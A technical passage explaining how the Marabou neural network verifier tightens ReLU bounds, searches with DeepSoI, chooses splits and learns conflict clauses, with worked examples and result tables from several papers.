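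Splitting on the first ReLU is enough to rule out v31 ≥ 1.5. If that ReLU is active, x is at least 0, so v22b is at most 0 and v22f must be 0. The output is then v21f, which is at most 1. If the ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0, so v21f is 0 and the output is v22f, which is also at most 1. Splitting on one ReLU also fixes the phase of the other, so the search has two leaves instead of the four phase combinations of the naive method.

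The triangle relaxation needs no split. It keeps x in the formula, so the two occurrences of x cancel and the output is at most 1 over this range, as the earlier calculation for |x| showed.

The solver can also use the rows to refute the query without a split if it reasons backwards from the output as well as forwards. Since v21f = v31 − v22f − a3, it is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the first ReLU is active. Then x is at least 0.5, v22b is at most −0.5, the second ReLU is inactive, and v31 is at most 1, below the required 1.5. This works here because the output is the sum of only two ReLUs. If it were the sum of 50, each between 0 and 1, the same step would show only that each one is at least 1.5 − 49 = −47.5, which is weaker than the known bound of 0. Larger networks need bounds that track how neurons depend on each other.

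### Marabou's seven analyses

Marabou has a component for this purpose, the network-level reasoner, which works on the network's layers instead of on separate rows. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists seven analyses that the reasoner can run. The table gives them roughly in order of increasing computation.

| Analysis | What it computes | Main cost | External solver |
|---|---|---|---|
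| Interval propagation | A range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer | One pass through the network | No |
| Symbolic propagation | Linear expressions in the network's inputs that bound each neuron | One pass, with a coefficient for every input | No |
| DeepPoly/CROWN (default) | Linear bounds in terms of the previous layer, traced back to the inputs | A backward pass for each layer | No |
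| LP-based | Each neuron's minimum and maximum under relaxed ReLU constraints | Two linear programs per neuron | Yes |
| Forward-backward | Bounds that also take the query's output constraints into account | Two linear programs per neuron in each round | Yes |
| MILP-based | Each neuron's minimum and maximum with exact ReLU constraints | Two mixed-integer programs per neuron | Yes |
| Iterative propagation | Phases that no solution of the query can have | A short solver run for each unfixed ReLU, repeated | Yes |

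Symbolic propagation can give tighter bounds than interval propagation because it carries formulas forward instead of numbers. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, and one neuron is x and another is −x, symbolic propagation gives their sum as exactly 0, while interval propagation gives a range from −2 to 2. The solver substitutes the bounds on x only at the end.

DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods from 2018 and 2019, enclose each unfixed ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is α · vb for some α between 0 and 1, so it is one of the triangle's two lower edges or a line between them. To bound a neuron, the methods replace each ReLU with the appropriate line, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. On the small network, they first get v31 ≤ (v21b + 1)/2 + (v22b + 1)/2, then substitute x and −x to get v31 ≤ 1. This refutes the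 query with a few multiplications and no linear program.

The LP-based analysis finds the smallest and largest value of each neuron subject to all the relaxed constraints at once. It can use both lower edges of each ReLU's triangle, whereas DeepPoly must choose one lower line per ReLU before it substitutes. The MILP-based analysis also adds a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU, which makes the encoding exact. Its bounds can therefore be the tightest possible, but computing each one may require a search that takes exponential time.

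Iterative propagation, introduced as a preprocessing step in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020), tests directly whether a ReLU phase is impossible. It provisionally puts a ReLU in one phase and tries to solve the query within a short time limit. If the result is unsat, the solver fixes the ReLU in the other phase. The procedure goes through the unfixed ReLUs repeatedly until it stops making progress. It works well for ReLUs with lopsided bounds. If vb lies between −1 and 9, for example, the inactive phase covers only a tenth of the range and is often quick to refute, whereas an ordinary split would leave an active branch almost as hard as the original query. The short runs are independent, so many processors can share them. Wu and colleagues report that the step significantly simplifies verification problems.

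### When the analyses run

Marabou runs the chosen analysis whenever the search reaches a new state, such as after a split. It starts from the latest bounds and immediately returns the results to the search. The analysis requires the network's layer structure, which Marabou infers from the query's constraints, even if the user entered those constraints one by one. If Marabou cannot infer the layers, the network-level reasoner stays off.

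Simplex uses these results as tighter bounds on its existing variables. If a variable's current value now lies outside its bounds, simplex repairs it with the usual updates and pivots. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the branch is unsatisfiable.

Marabou also represents a fixed phase as a bound. For each ReLU, it adds a variable d = vf − vb, which can never be negative. Lowering the upper bound of d to 0 forces vf = vb, the active phase, while lowering the upper bound of vf to 0 gives the inactive phase. Neither requires a new equation in the tableau. Bounds that depend on a split hold only in that branch, so the solver restores the earlier bounds when it backtracks.

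Isac describes bound propagation as an incomplete method that can eliminate ReLU phases and detect unsatisfiability early. Marabou as a whole is still complete because its search can split on any ReLUs that bound propagation leaves undecided.

### Working backwards from the violation

Forward analyses compute what a network can output and only then compare the result with the query. If the property holds, much of this computation describes outputs that are irrelevant to a violation. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) developed forward-backward analysis to avoid this in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*. The imprecision of a forward analysis can grow exponentially with depth, and their networks, which assign computing jobs to a cluster, have 140 layers, counting weighted sums and activations separately.

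The method starts with an ordinary DeepPoly pass. It then adds the output constraints that describe a violation and moves back through the layers. At each layer, it solves two linear programs per neuron, using the relaxed constraints between that layer and the output. The next forward pass starts from the narrower bounds. In a small example, a violation would require one hidden neuron to be at most −1.5, but the permitted inputs keep it between −0.1 and 1. These ranges do not overlap, so the property holds and no case split is needed.

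The analysis can process neurons in the same layer in parallel across processors. For piecewise-linear networks, it stops when a round fixes no further phases, usually within six rounds.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in a verification tool called vegas. The first two rows of the table show how many queries vegas solved within an hour when Gurobi completed the search with a MILP encoding. The other rows show how many properties the analysis proved without any search. The scheduler queries in those rows allow smaller changes to the input. The last two rows concern robustness on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

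| Queries | Forward only | One backward round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 scheduler queries, 5 jobs, with search | 26 | 46 | 49 |
| 232 scheduler queries, 10 jobs, with search | 207 | 224 | 226 |
| 66 scheduler queries, 5 jobs, no search | 0 | 22 | 25 |
| 232 scheduler queries, 10 jobs, no search | 0 | 83 | 94 |
| 100 digit queries, 5 layers of 100 neurons, no search | 31 | 52 | 56 |
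| 100 digit queries, 8 layers of 100 neurons, no search | 24 | 43 | 46 |

Most of the gain comes from the first backward round. When combined with search, repeating the rounds solved two more of the 10-job queries than a single round did, but raised the average time per solved query from 206 to 324 seconds. The extra rounds help more on the hardest queries. When Wu and colleagues doubled the time limit for the 23 queries that remained unsolved, repeated rounds solved four of them, compared with one for a single round.

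### Bounds that cover several ReLUs

All the relaxations described so far enclose one ReLU at a time, which limits how tight they can be. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x for x between −1 and 1 always outputs 0. But at x = 0 the two triangles allow the first ReLU to output 0.5 and the second to output 0, so the best upper bound they give is 0.5. Because the triangle is already the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, removing this error requires a constraint that involves both ReLUs, such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

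Verifiers can compute such constraints for groups of neurons throughout a network, but this takes a lot of time. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, added a cheaper version to Marabou that computes them for only two or three neurons at a time. It works in four steps:

- Run DeepPoly, and stop if it already proves unsat.
- Score the unfixed neurons, pick the layer with the highest total, and take the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it. The score estimates how wide a range the neuron's phases leave for the network's output, and it is an adaptation of a heuristic for choosing splits.
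- Compute linear constraints that combine the chosen neurons.
- Use the new constraints in forward and backward linear programs, which Gurobi solves, to tighten bounds throughout the network.

The third step covers linear combinations of neurons in which each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 and at least two are non-zero. For d neurons there are 3^d − 2d − 1 of these, which gives 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three. For each combination, the method computes the tightest bound it can prove. With two ReLUs, it also computes a bound for each of the four active/inactive cases, where both ReLUs are exactly linear, and keeps the loosest of the four. This is sound because every input belongs to at least one of the cases.

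Marabou repeats the steps until no bound improves or ten rounds have passed. It does this only once, before the search begins, and then goes back to plain DeepPoly, because repeating the full method at every state would take far too long.

Shmuel and Katz compared four choices for this initial analysis on 344 robustness queries about MNIST classifiers with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. Each query had a time limit of 235 minutes on a two-core machine. Many of the networks use leaky ReLUs, which output a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero. The table shows how many queries each choice solved. "Partial" is the new method, and "all neurons" is a variant that computes joint constraints for nearly every neuron.

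| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Forward-backward | Partial | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
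| Total | 344 | 202 | 194 | 301 | 94 |

The partial method solved 49% more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of the 99 additional queries came from one network, which has eight layers of 100 neurons. When Shmuel and Katz picked a layer and its neurons at random, Marabou still solved 273 queries. The scoring helped on only two networks, one with sign and max functions and one with bilinear and softmax functions.

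They also report that the average time per solved query fell by 17%, from 751 to 619 seconds. The evidence that the method is faster is much weaker than the evidence that it solves more queries, because the two averages cover different sets of queries and the network with sign and max functions dominates both. Without that network, the averages are about 165 seconds for DeepPoly and 270 for the partial method, which solved many more of the hard queries.

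Forward-backward analysis did no better than DeepPoly here, although two of the benchmarks come from the study that introduced it. A long search can often prove what better initial bounds would have proved, so an advantage measured without search may disappear once search is added. Search does not explain the difference on the network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where forward-backward analysis in vegas proved 46 properties with no search, while Marabou, with Shmuel and Katz's implementation of the analysis, solved only 33 queries in up to four hours each. The implementations or the exact queries must differ, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

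### When tighter bounds are worth the time

A ten-second analysis adds almost three hours if it runs at each of 1,000 search states, but only ten seconds if it runs once. Bounds found before the first split also hold in every branch, and fixing k ReLUs at that point divides the worst-case number of phase combinations by 2^k. It therefore makes sense to use a slow analysis at the start and a fast one during the search, as Shmuel and Katz do. Reluplex already did something similar, tightening bounds using one row after each pivot and all rows only occasionally.

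The extra work can make easy queries slower. For all but one of their networks, Shmuel and Katz found several dozen queries that plain DeepPoly solved faster than the partial method. In the scheduler experiments, the forward-only version was faster on some easy queries, and the benefit of a backward round became clear only with time limits above 100 seconds. Repeated rounds did better than a single round only with limits above 1,000 seconds.

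Further effort on the same query also brings diminishing gains. The partial method solved 298 queries with one round and 301 with ten, while the average time rose from 451 to 619 seconds. But how much effort is worthwhile depends on the network. Computing joint constraints for nearly all neurons was by far the worst choice overall and solved no queries on three of the six networks, yet it was the only method to solve all 36 queries on the network with bilinear and softmax functions.

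## How does the solver search for a solution and choose the next split?

Tight bounds fix many ReLUs, but usually not all. At each search state, the solver looks for values that satisfy the unfixed ReLUs and, if it finds none, picks one of them to split. Reluplex looked for these values by repairing one ReLU at a time. Marabou now uses DeepSoI, which *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The Marabou 2.0 paper (Wu and colleagues) reports that DeepSoI is the default at every search state and consistently outperforms Reluplex's repairs.

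### Why single repairs can stall

In the small network with inputs from −1 to 1, the query is whether v31 can be at least 0.5. If simplex has reached x = 0, v21f = 0.5 and v22f = 0, the first ReLU is violated. The solver can repair it by lowering v21f to 0, but then the two ReLU outputs no longer add up to 0.5. Simplex can restore the sum by raising v22f to 0.5, but this violates the second ReLU. Repairing that one in the same way returns the solver to the assignment it started from. The input stays at 0 throughout, although every solution has x ≥ 0.5 or x ≤ −0.5.

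Because the repair step doesn't account for the linear constraints and simplex doesn't account for the ReLUs, each can undo the other's changes until the repair limit forces a split. Reluplex doesn't measure whether a repair brings the values as a whole closer to a solution. DeepSoI adds such a measure, an objective function that simplex can reduce.

### The sum of infeasibilities

DeepSoI works inside the triangle relaxation, where the output y of a ReLU with input x always satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The error of that ReLU is

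- E = min(y − x, y)

The term y − x is zero when the ReLU behaves as active, and the term y is zero when it behaves as inactive. Neither term is negative inside the triangle, so the error E is zero exactly when y = max(0, x). At x = 0 and y = 0.5, for example, the error is 0.5. The sum of infeasibilities adds these errors over all ReLUs, and a point of the relaxation solves the query exactly when this sum is zero.

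A linear program cannot minimise the total directly, because the minimum of two linear functions is not linear. DeepSoI therefore chooses one term for each ReLU, y − x for active or y for inactive. These choices together are called a phase pattern, and they make the cost linear. If its minimum is zero, every chosen term is zero and the solver has a solution. Any solution also has zero cost under the pattern that matches its phases, so the query is sat exactly when some pattern has a minimum of zero.

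A phase pattern is much weaker than a case split. It adds no constraints, so the linear program can still move anywhere in the relaxation, and only the cost changes. The small network has four patterns for the query v31 ≥ 0.5:

| First ReLU (v21) | Second ReLU (v22) | Cost | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | v21f + v22f = v31 | 0.5 |
| active | inactive | (v21f − x) + v22f = v31 − x | 0, e.g. at x = 0.5 |
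| inactive | active | v21f + (v22f + x) = v31 + x | 0, e.g. at x = −0.5 |
| active | active | (v21f − x) + (v22f + x) = v31 | 0.5 |

Under the first pattern, the cost equals the output, which the query requires to be at least 0.5. After v21 is changed to active, raising x lowers the cost, which reaches zero at x = 0.5 with v21f = 0.5 and v22f = 0. Unlike the repair, this step changes the input and both hidden neurons together, and it always satisfies the linear constraints.

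### Random changes of phase

With n unfixed ReLUs there are 2^n patterns, so DeepSoI samples them:

- Solve the relaxation without any cost. If it has no solution, this branch is unsat. If the solution already satisfies every ReLU, the query is sat.
- Otherwise, take a starting pattern from the phases in that solution, and minimise its cost.
- Pick a ReLU at random, swap its term for the other one, and minimise the new cost.
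- Keep the new pattern or return to the old one, according to the acceptance rule below.
- Repeat until the cost is zero or the solver has rejected T patterns. In the second case, split a ReLU.

If c is the current minimum cost and c′ the new one, the solver accepts the change with probability

- min(1, exp(−β(c′ − c)))

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to sample from a large set while favouring low-cost members. The solver always accepts a change that lowers the cost and sometimes accepts one that raises it, so it can leave a pattern that has a lower cost than all its neighbours but isn't a solution. Wu and colleagues set β to 10, so the solver accepts an increase of 0.1 with probability 0.37 and an increase of 0.5 with probability 0.007. On the small network, starting with both ReLUs inactive, either possible change lowers the cost from 0.5 to 0, and the search ends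 after one step.

Successive linear programs differ only in their objective function, so simplex can continue from its last solution. Marabou can solve them with its own simplex engine or with an external solver such as Gurobi, which can be faster.

The 2022 paper proves that the probability of DeepSoI visiting any given pattern approaches 1 as the number of steps goes to infinity. This holds because the number of patterns is finite, any pattern can be reached from any other by changing one ReLU at a time, and each change has a positive chance of acceptance. If a solution exists, the search will therefore eventually try a pattern with zero cost, which the Marabou 2.0 paper describes as provably converging to a solution. But the theorem gives no rate, and the search could take exponentially long. The theorem also assumes that the search never stops, whereas the solver in the experiments gave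 up at each state after two rejections (T = 2), so it still needs case splits for completeness.

### Rules for choosing a split

A poor split can double the work and achieve little. Wu and colleagues observed in their 2020 paper on parallel solving that, for many possible splits, at least one of the two resulting problems took about as long to solve as the original. Marabou has accumulated several rules for avoiding such splits.

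| Rule | What it measures | When the solver uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair count | How often the solver has repaired a ReLU | During Reluplex's repair process |
| Polarity | How evenly a ReLU's input bounds lie around zero | At any time, including before the search has begun |
| Earliest layer | How many later neurons a split can affect | Together with polarity |
| BaBSR | How much a split should tighten the relaxation's bound on the output | At any time |
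| Pseudo-impact | How much changing a ReLU's term has moved the DeepSoI cost | Below the first few levels of the search tree |

The repair count identifies ReLUs that are hard to satisfy, but it doesn't measure what a split would achieve. The right threshold also varies. Katz and colleagues split after five repairs, while the 2020 version of Marabou split after 20, or after one if the network had at most ten inputs. DeepSoI makes no repairs, so it needs a different score.

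Polarity depends only on the bounds l and u of the ReLU's input:

- p = (l + u)/(u − l)

A ReLU's polarity lies between −1 and 1. For example, it is 0.8 when the bounds are −1 and 9. Marabou considers only the first 5% of the unfixed ReLUs, in layer order, because tighter bounds in an early layer carry forward to more neurons. From these it picks the ReLU with polarity closest to 0, since both branches should then be noticeably easier to solve. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same combination of layer order and polarity to networks whose activation function is the sign of the input.

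The solver can also use polarity to choose which branch to explore first. If polarity is positive, the active phase covers the wider range and is more likely to contain a solution. The order mostly matters for sat queries, because the solver must refute both branches anyway to return unsat. In a test with 680 queries, adding this rule raised the number of solved sat queries from 101 to 105 and solved unsat queries from 458 to 461. The unsat count may have risen because the same rule guided the repairs and so changed which ReLUs the solver split.

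*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) introduced BaBSR, which estimates how much each split would improve the relaxation. It scores every ReLU in one backward pass through the network. Unlike polarity, which uses only a neuron's own range, BaBSR also accounts for how the neuron affects the output.

Pseudo-impact uses information that DeepSoI has already computed. Each ReLU starts with a score of 0. Whenever the solver tries changing that ReLU's term, it updates the score:

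- PI ← γ · PI + (1 − γ) · |c′ − c|

With γ = 0.5, as in the experiments, the change that lowered the cost from 0.5 to 0 on the small network gives v21 a score of 0.25. Recent changes count most, because old ones may reflect a very different pattern. The solver splits the ReLU with the highest score because fixing it should change the cost a lot. A large change in either direction is useful, since a fall brings the search closer to a solution and a rise brings it closer to showing that there is none. Near the top of the tree, the solver has tried few changes and the scores are unreliable, so for roughly the first three levels it uses a fixed rule such as polarity or BaBSR.

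### The 2022 experiments

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), three classify small colour images (CIFAR10), three estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet), and two classify traffic signs. They ran 90 queries per network, each on one processor thread with a one-hour limit. The table shows how many queries each configuration solved. Every configuration except MILP uses Marabou's search with DeepPoly bounds, and "LP only" solves the relaxation at each state without minimising the cost function.

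| Networks | Queries | MILP | LP only, polarity | DeepSoI, polarity | DeepSoI, pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 270 | 129 | 92 | 136 | 136 |
| Taxiway | 270 | 219 | 127 | 237 | 248 |
| Colour images | 270 | 144 | 65 | 161 | 166 |
| Traffic signs | 180 | 180 | 180 | 179 | 180 |
| Published total | 990 | 673 | 463 | 711 | 730 |

(Three of the published totals differ by one or two from the sums of the published rows.)

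Adding the local search, which is the only difference between the two middle configurations, solved 248 more queries. Switching from polarity to pseudo-impact solved another 19. Results were similar on a second set of 540 queries, in which the wrong label was always the one the network ranked second. The LP alone solved 153 of these, DeepSoI solved 294, and DeepSoI with pseudo-impact solved 307. The exact form of the local search mattered less, as a greedy version that jumps to a random neighbour only when no neighbour has a lower cost solved 721 of the original 990.

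On the same 990 queries, Marabou's implementation of Reluplex solved 263, and it solved none on three of the networks. The gap between Reluplex and DeepSoI probably overstates the benefit of DeepSoI, because the DeepSoI runs used Gurobi to solve their linear programs, while Reluplex makes its repairs inside its own simplex tableau. The comparison with "LP only" is a better measure of that benefit.

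DeepSoI also spends more time at each state before it splits. ERAN, another complete CPU-based verifier, solved more queries than DeepSoI within the first 30 seconds, but only 663 within the hour. The MILP encoding did better than DeepSoI on some of the smaller networks, including the smallest digit classifier, where it solved 77 queries and DeepSoI solved 70.

### Sat and unsat queries

Local search can answer a sat query by finding a single satisfying input, but it cannot succeed on an unsat query because no such input exists. A positive minimum for one activation pattern does not rule out a solution in another, so the solver would have to try every pattern to conclude that there is no solution.

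The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x shows the difference. Its output is always 0, but for x between −1 and 1 the relaxation allows up to 0.5. Suppose the query asks for an output of at least 0.25 over this range. All four phase patterns have a minimum cost of exactly 0.25, so changing phases never lowers the minimum cost. A single case split proves that the query has no solution, because the sign of x determines both phases and the output is 0 in each branch.

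The experiments fit this explanation. Wu and colleagues ran two DeepSoI configurations in parallel and compared them with ERAN on two threads. DeepSoI's advantage was mainly on sat queries, while on unsat queries each side solved only a few that the other did not. They also varied the number of rejections T on 360 queries, using Marabou's own simplex engine. Raising T from 1 to 6 increased the number of sat queries solved from 192 to 207, but the number of unsat queries solved stayed between 89 and 91.

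A longer local search still helped indirectly on unsat queries, because simplex deduces bounds while it minimises the cost function, and Marabou's engine keeps them. On the unsat queries that every setting solved, the average number of search states fell from 12,948 at T = 1 to 5,586 at T = 4. But the average time was lowest at T = 3, at 84 seconds, and had more than doubled by T = 6.

Adversarial attacks, which are programs that search only for violations, find sat answers much faster than DeepSoI but can miss some that it finds. Wu and colleagues compared DeepSoI with AutoAttack, a leading attack program, in 120 cases. They took the smallest image change AutoAttack could find that fooled a digit classifier, then used DeepSoI to search for a smaller one. DeepSoI found one in 53% of the cases, reducing the size of the change by an average of 26%.

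Anything that makes branches fail sooner helps the solver with unsat queries, and tighter bounds do this most directly. In the 680-query test, iterative propagation raised the number of solved unsat queries from 458 to 463, while solved sat queries fell from 101 to 99. *PICID* (2025) derives conflict clauses from Marabou's proofs of unsatisfiability so that the solver doesn't refute the same combination of phases twice. The choice of split also matters because it determines how many branches the solver must refute.

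### Looking ahead before splitting

All the rules so far predict the effect of a split without trying it. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, spend time on trial splits instead. Their version for Marabou selects ten candidates by polarity. For each one, it simulates a split and then a second split in each branch, runs bound propagation, and counts how many ReLUs become fixed. If a split fixes a ReLUs in one branch and b in the other, its score is

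- ab/(a + b + 1)

A split that fixes five ReLUs in each branch scores 2.3, while one that fixes nine in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8. Marabou scores splits this way at the top five levels of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most branches, and then returns to BaBSR or pseudo-impact. The table shows how many queries each version solved within 30 minutes on four processor cores. NAP contains properties about patterns of active neurons, and NN4Sys contains networks used inside computer systems.

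| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |
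| Total | 2,355 | 1,192 | 1,228 | 1,174 | 1,201 |

Davis and colleagues report that lookahead lets Marabou solve up to 57% more queries. That figure comes from the NAP benchmark, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47. Over all six benchmarks the gain is 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact. The NAP result also depends heavily on the lookahead depth. Marabou solved 47 queries at depth five but only 36 at each of depths one, four, six and eight, so much of the 57% may be luck. The extra time spent on trial splits is clearest on easy queries. One went from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while a hard one fell from 538 to 66 seconds. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 queries and the existing rule solved 617, though lookahead was faster on average on every network.

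In the columns without lookahead, BaBSR solved more queries overall than pseudo-impact, which Davis and colleagues call Marabou's state-of-the-art rule. BaBSR was well ahead on the deep, narrow digit network, while pseudo-impact did better on the networks with two and four wide layers. No fixed rule is best on every network, and Isac's 2026 tutorial accordingly presents the rule as an option for the user to set.

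Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, train a program to choose the next split at each state of the search. Its inputs are each ReLU's bounds, phase, error in the sum of infeasibilities, polarity and BaBSR score, plus the search depth and the number of unfixed ReLUs. It picks both the ReLU and the phase to try. The program starts from recorded examples of good searches and improves its choices by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties. On ACAS Xu queries, it solved more than Marabou's fixed rules did and cut the average time by 6% to 56%. It often made the same choices as the best fixed rule for the query and sometimes found better ones. The method is meant for running many queries on one network, and so far it has been tested only on networks with 300 ReLUs.

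Trial splits can also produce facts that hold for the whole query. Suppose a neuron's input is at least 0.1 when some other ReLU is active and at least 0.3 when that ReLU is inactive. Every solution falls into one of the two cases, so the input is always at least 0.1, and the neuron is active whichever ReLU the solver splits next. On NN4Sys, using these deductions cut the average time per solved query from 148 to 115 seconds. On NAP, they did not change the number of queries solved.

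## What can the solver learn from a branch that fails?

Lookahead uses trial splits to deduce facts that hold for the whole query, and a failed branch can also supply such facts. The failure proves that some combination of phases has no solution. If the solver can identify which phases caused the failure, it can avoid that combination in the rest of the search.

### Jumping back over irrelevant splits

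Reluplex already used a simple version of this idea, called back-jumping. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and then finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Ordinary backtracking undoes split 8 and tries the other phase. But split 5 may have directly caused the contradiction, even though the solver found it only after split 8. The other phases of splits 8, 7 and 6 would then fail for the same reason, so Reluplex undoes all three and goes straight to the other phase of split 5.

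Back-jumping avoids searching up to three subtrees here, but the solver does not record why the branch failed. If the contradiction depends only on the phases chosen in splits 2 and 5, the search may combine them again after changing split 3 or 4 and have to refute them again.

### Recording the reason

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) adds the missing record. It is a standard technique in SAT solvers, which decide formulas made up only of true-or-false variables. In a network, each such variable stands for the phase of one ReLU. The search repeats four steps:

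- Conflict: the solver finds that the current phases allow no solution.
- Clause: it works out which phases caused the failure and records a conflict clause, which states that they cannot all hold together.
- Jump: it undoes splits back to the earliest point at which all but one of the clause's phases are still in place.
- Propagation: it puts the remaining ReLU in the opposite phase without a split. It does the same later, whenever all but one of a clause's phases hold.

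We can see this on the small network by adding a second input w and a third ReLU, v23, which depends only on w and has no effect on v31. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the query is whether v31 ≥ 0.5 is possible. To keep the example short, we assume the solver computes bounds only once, at the start.

The solver first makes v23 active, then v21, then v22. With v21 and v22 both active, v31 = x − x = 0, which contradicts v31 ≥ 0.5, so the solver learns the clause "v21 and v22 are not both active". It then returns to the point where v21 was active and v22 undecided. The clause now makes v22 inactive, and x = 0.5 solves the query.

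The clause does not mention v23, so it holds in both of that ReLU's phases. This makes no difference to a query that the solver has already answered, but it matters if the query is unsat. If the query asks for v31 ≥ 1.5 instead, the search runs as follows:

- v21 and v22 both active gives v31 = 0. The solver learns the same clause as before and makes v22 inactive.
- v22 inactive leaves v31 = v21f, which is at most 1. This failure depends only on v22, so the new clause is "v22 is active", and the solver jumps back to the start.
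- v22 is now active, so the first clause makes v21 inactive. That leaves v31 = v22f, which is also at most 1. No decisions remain to undo, and the answer is unsat.

The solver has hit three failures and never tried v23 in its inactive phase. Without learning or back-jumping, it would have hit the same three failures in each phase of v23, six in total. With ten irrelevant ReLUs decided first, the total would have been 3 × 2^10 = 3,072.

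### Finding the phases responsible

To learn from a failed branch, the solver must identify which phases caused the failure. It can do this using Farkas' lemma, which states that a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds. For a weighted sum c1x1 + … + cnxn = 0, the solver computes the largest value that the bounds allow on the left side, just as it does when it tightens a row's upper bound. If this value is below 0, no solution exists.

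For the first failure above, with v31 ≥ 0.5, the equations are

- v11 − v21b = 0
- −v11 − v22b = 0
- v21f + v22f − v31 = 0
- v21f − v21b − d21 = 0
- v22f − v22b − d22 = 0

The last two define the extra variables that Marabou uses to represent phases, and a ReLU is active when its d is at most 0. Adding the first three equations and subtracting the last two gives

- d21 + d22 − v31 = 0

The left side is at most 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the equation cannot hold. The weights (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) are a Farkas certificate, which anyone can check with a few additions. The sum uses the bound v31 ≥ 0.5 from the query and two bounds from the decisions to make v21 and v22 active. Only these two decisions enter the clause, because the equations for v23 have weight 0.

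Simplex supplies the weights with almost no extra computation, because every row of its tableau is already a weighted sum of the original equations. The weights for deduced bounds are harder to track, since one bound may depend on thousands of earlier ones. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac and colleagues store one vector of weights for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, updating each vector when its bound tightens, so the memory required does not grow with the number of deductions.

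The solver stores each bound that follows from a ReLU as a separate lemma with its own certificate, because such a bound is not a weighted sum of equations. *PICID* describes how to trace a failure back through these lemmas until only the query's bounds and the decisions remain. Suppose the query asks for v31 ≥ 1.5 and the solver now tightens bounds after every split. Making v21 active then caps v31 at 1, as in the earlier refutation by a single split. The contradiction uses the lemma v22f ≤ 0, which depends on v22b ≤ 0, which in turn depends on the decision about v21, so the clause is "v21 is inactive".

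A certificate also guards against rounding errors, which are more dangerous when the solver learns clauses. A wrong refutation normally loses the solutions in one branch, but a wrong clause can remove solutions in branches the solver has not yet visited. Isac and colleagues checked certificates for 113 unsat ACAS Xu queries, with over 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed on 77 leaves, but the SMT solver cvc5 took under 20 seconds each to confirm that they were all unsat. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average.

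### Why short clauses matter

A solver could skip this analysis and record every decision on the failed branch in a clause. That clause would be valid but nearly useless, because longer clauses exclude fewer phase combinations. A clause with two phases excludes a quarter of them, while a clause with 30 excludes about one in a billion.

The long clause excludes nothing new within a single search tree. Any two branches take opposite phases at some split, so every later branch already differs from the failed one in at least one of the listed decisions. The clause can help only if the solver restarts with a different order of splits or moves on to another query.

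The solver can use Farkas certificates to shorten clauses further, because the contradiction is often stronger than necessary. Suppose the largest value of a weighted sum is −2, and one of its bounds is a lemma that lowered a variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. If the variable's coefficient is 1, restoring the old bound raises the largest value to −1, which is still a contradiction. The solver can therefore drop the lemma from the proof, along with any decision that only the lemma depended on.

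In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues apply this test to lemmas, starting with those that affect the sum least, and discard as many as they can. On ACAS Xu, an average proof contained 302,021 certificates for lemmas and leaves. Tracing which lemmas the proof used cut this to 59,231, and discarding the dispensable ones cut it further to 52,890. Across six benchmarks, their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and added 7% to 20% to the running time.

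These figures suggest that the solver's refutations do not use most of what it deduces. The experiments counted lemmas and leaves rather than the decisions behind them, so they do not show how short the resulting clauses would be. A proof could lose most of its lemmas and still depend on every split. *PICID* uses a variant of the method to derive its clauses, but the published algorithm only discards lemmas. A decision that appears directly in the weighted sum goes into the clause even if its effect on the sum is tiny.

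### Planet, NeuralSAT and Picid

Ehlers's 2017 solver, Planet, already combined a SAT solver with linear programming. When a set of phases is infeasible, Planet solves further linear programs to find a smaller set that is still infeasible. This gives short clauses, but each one requires several more calls to the linear programming solver.

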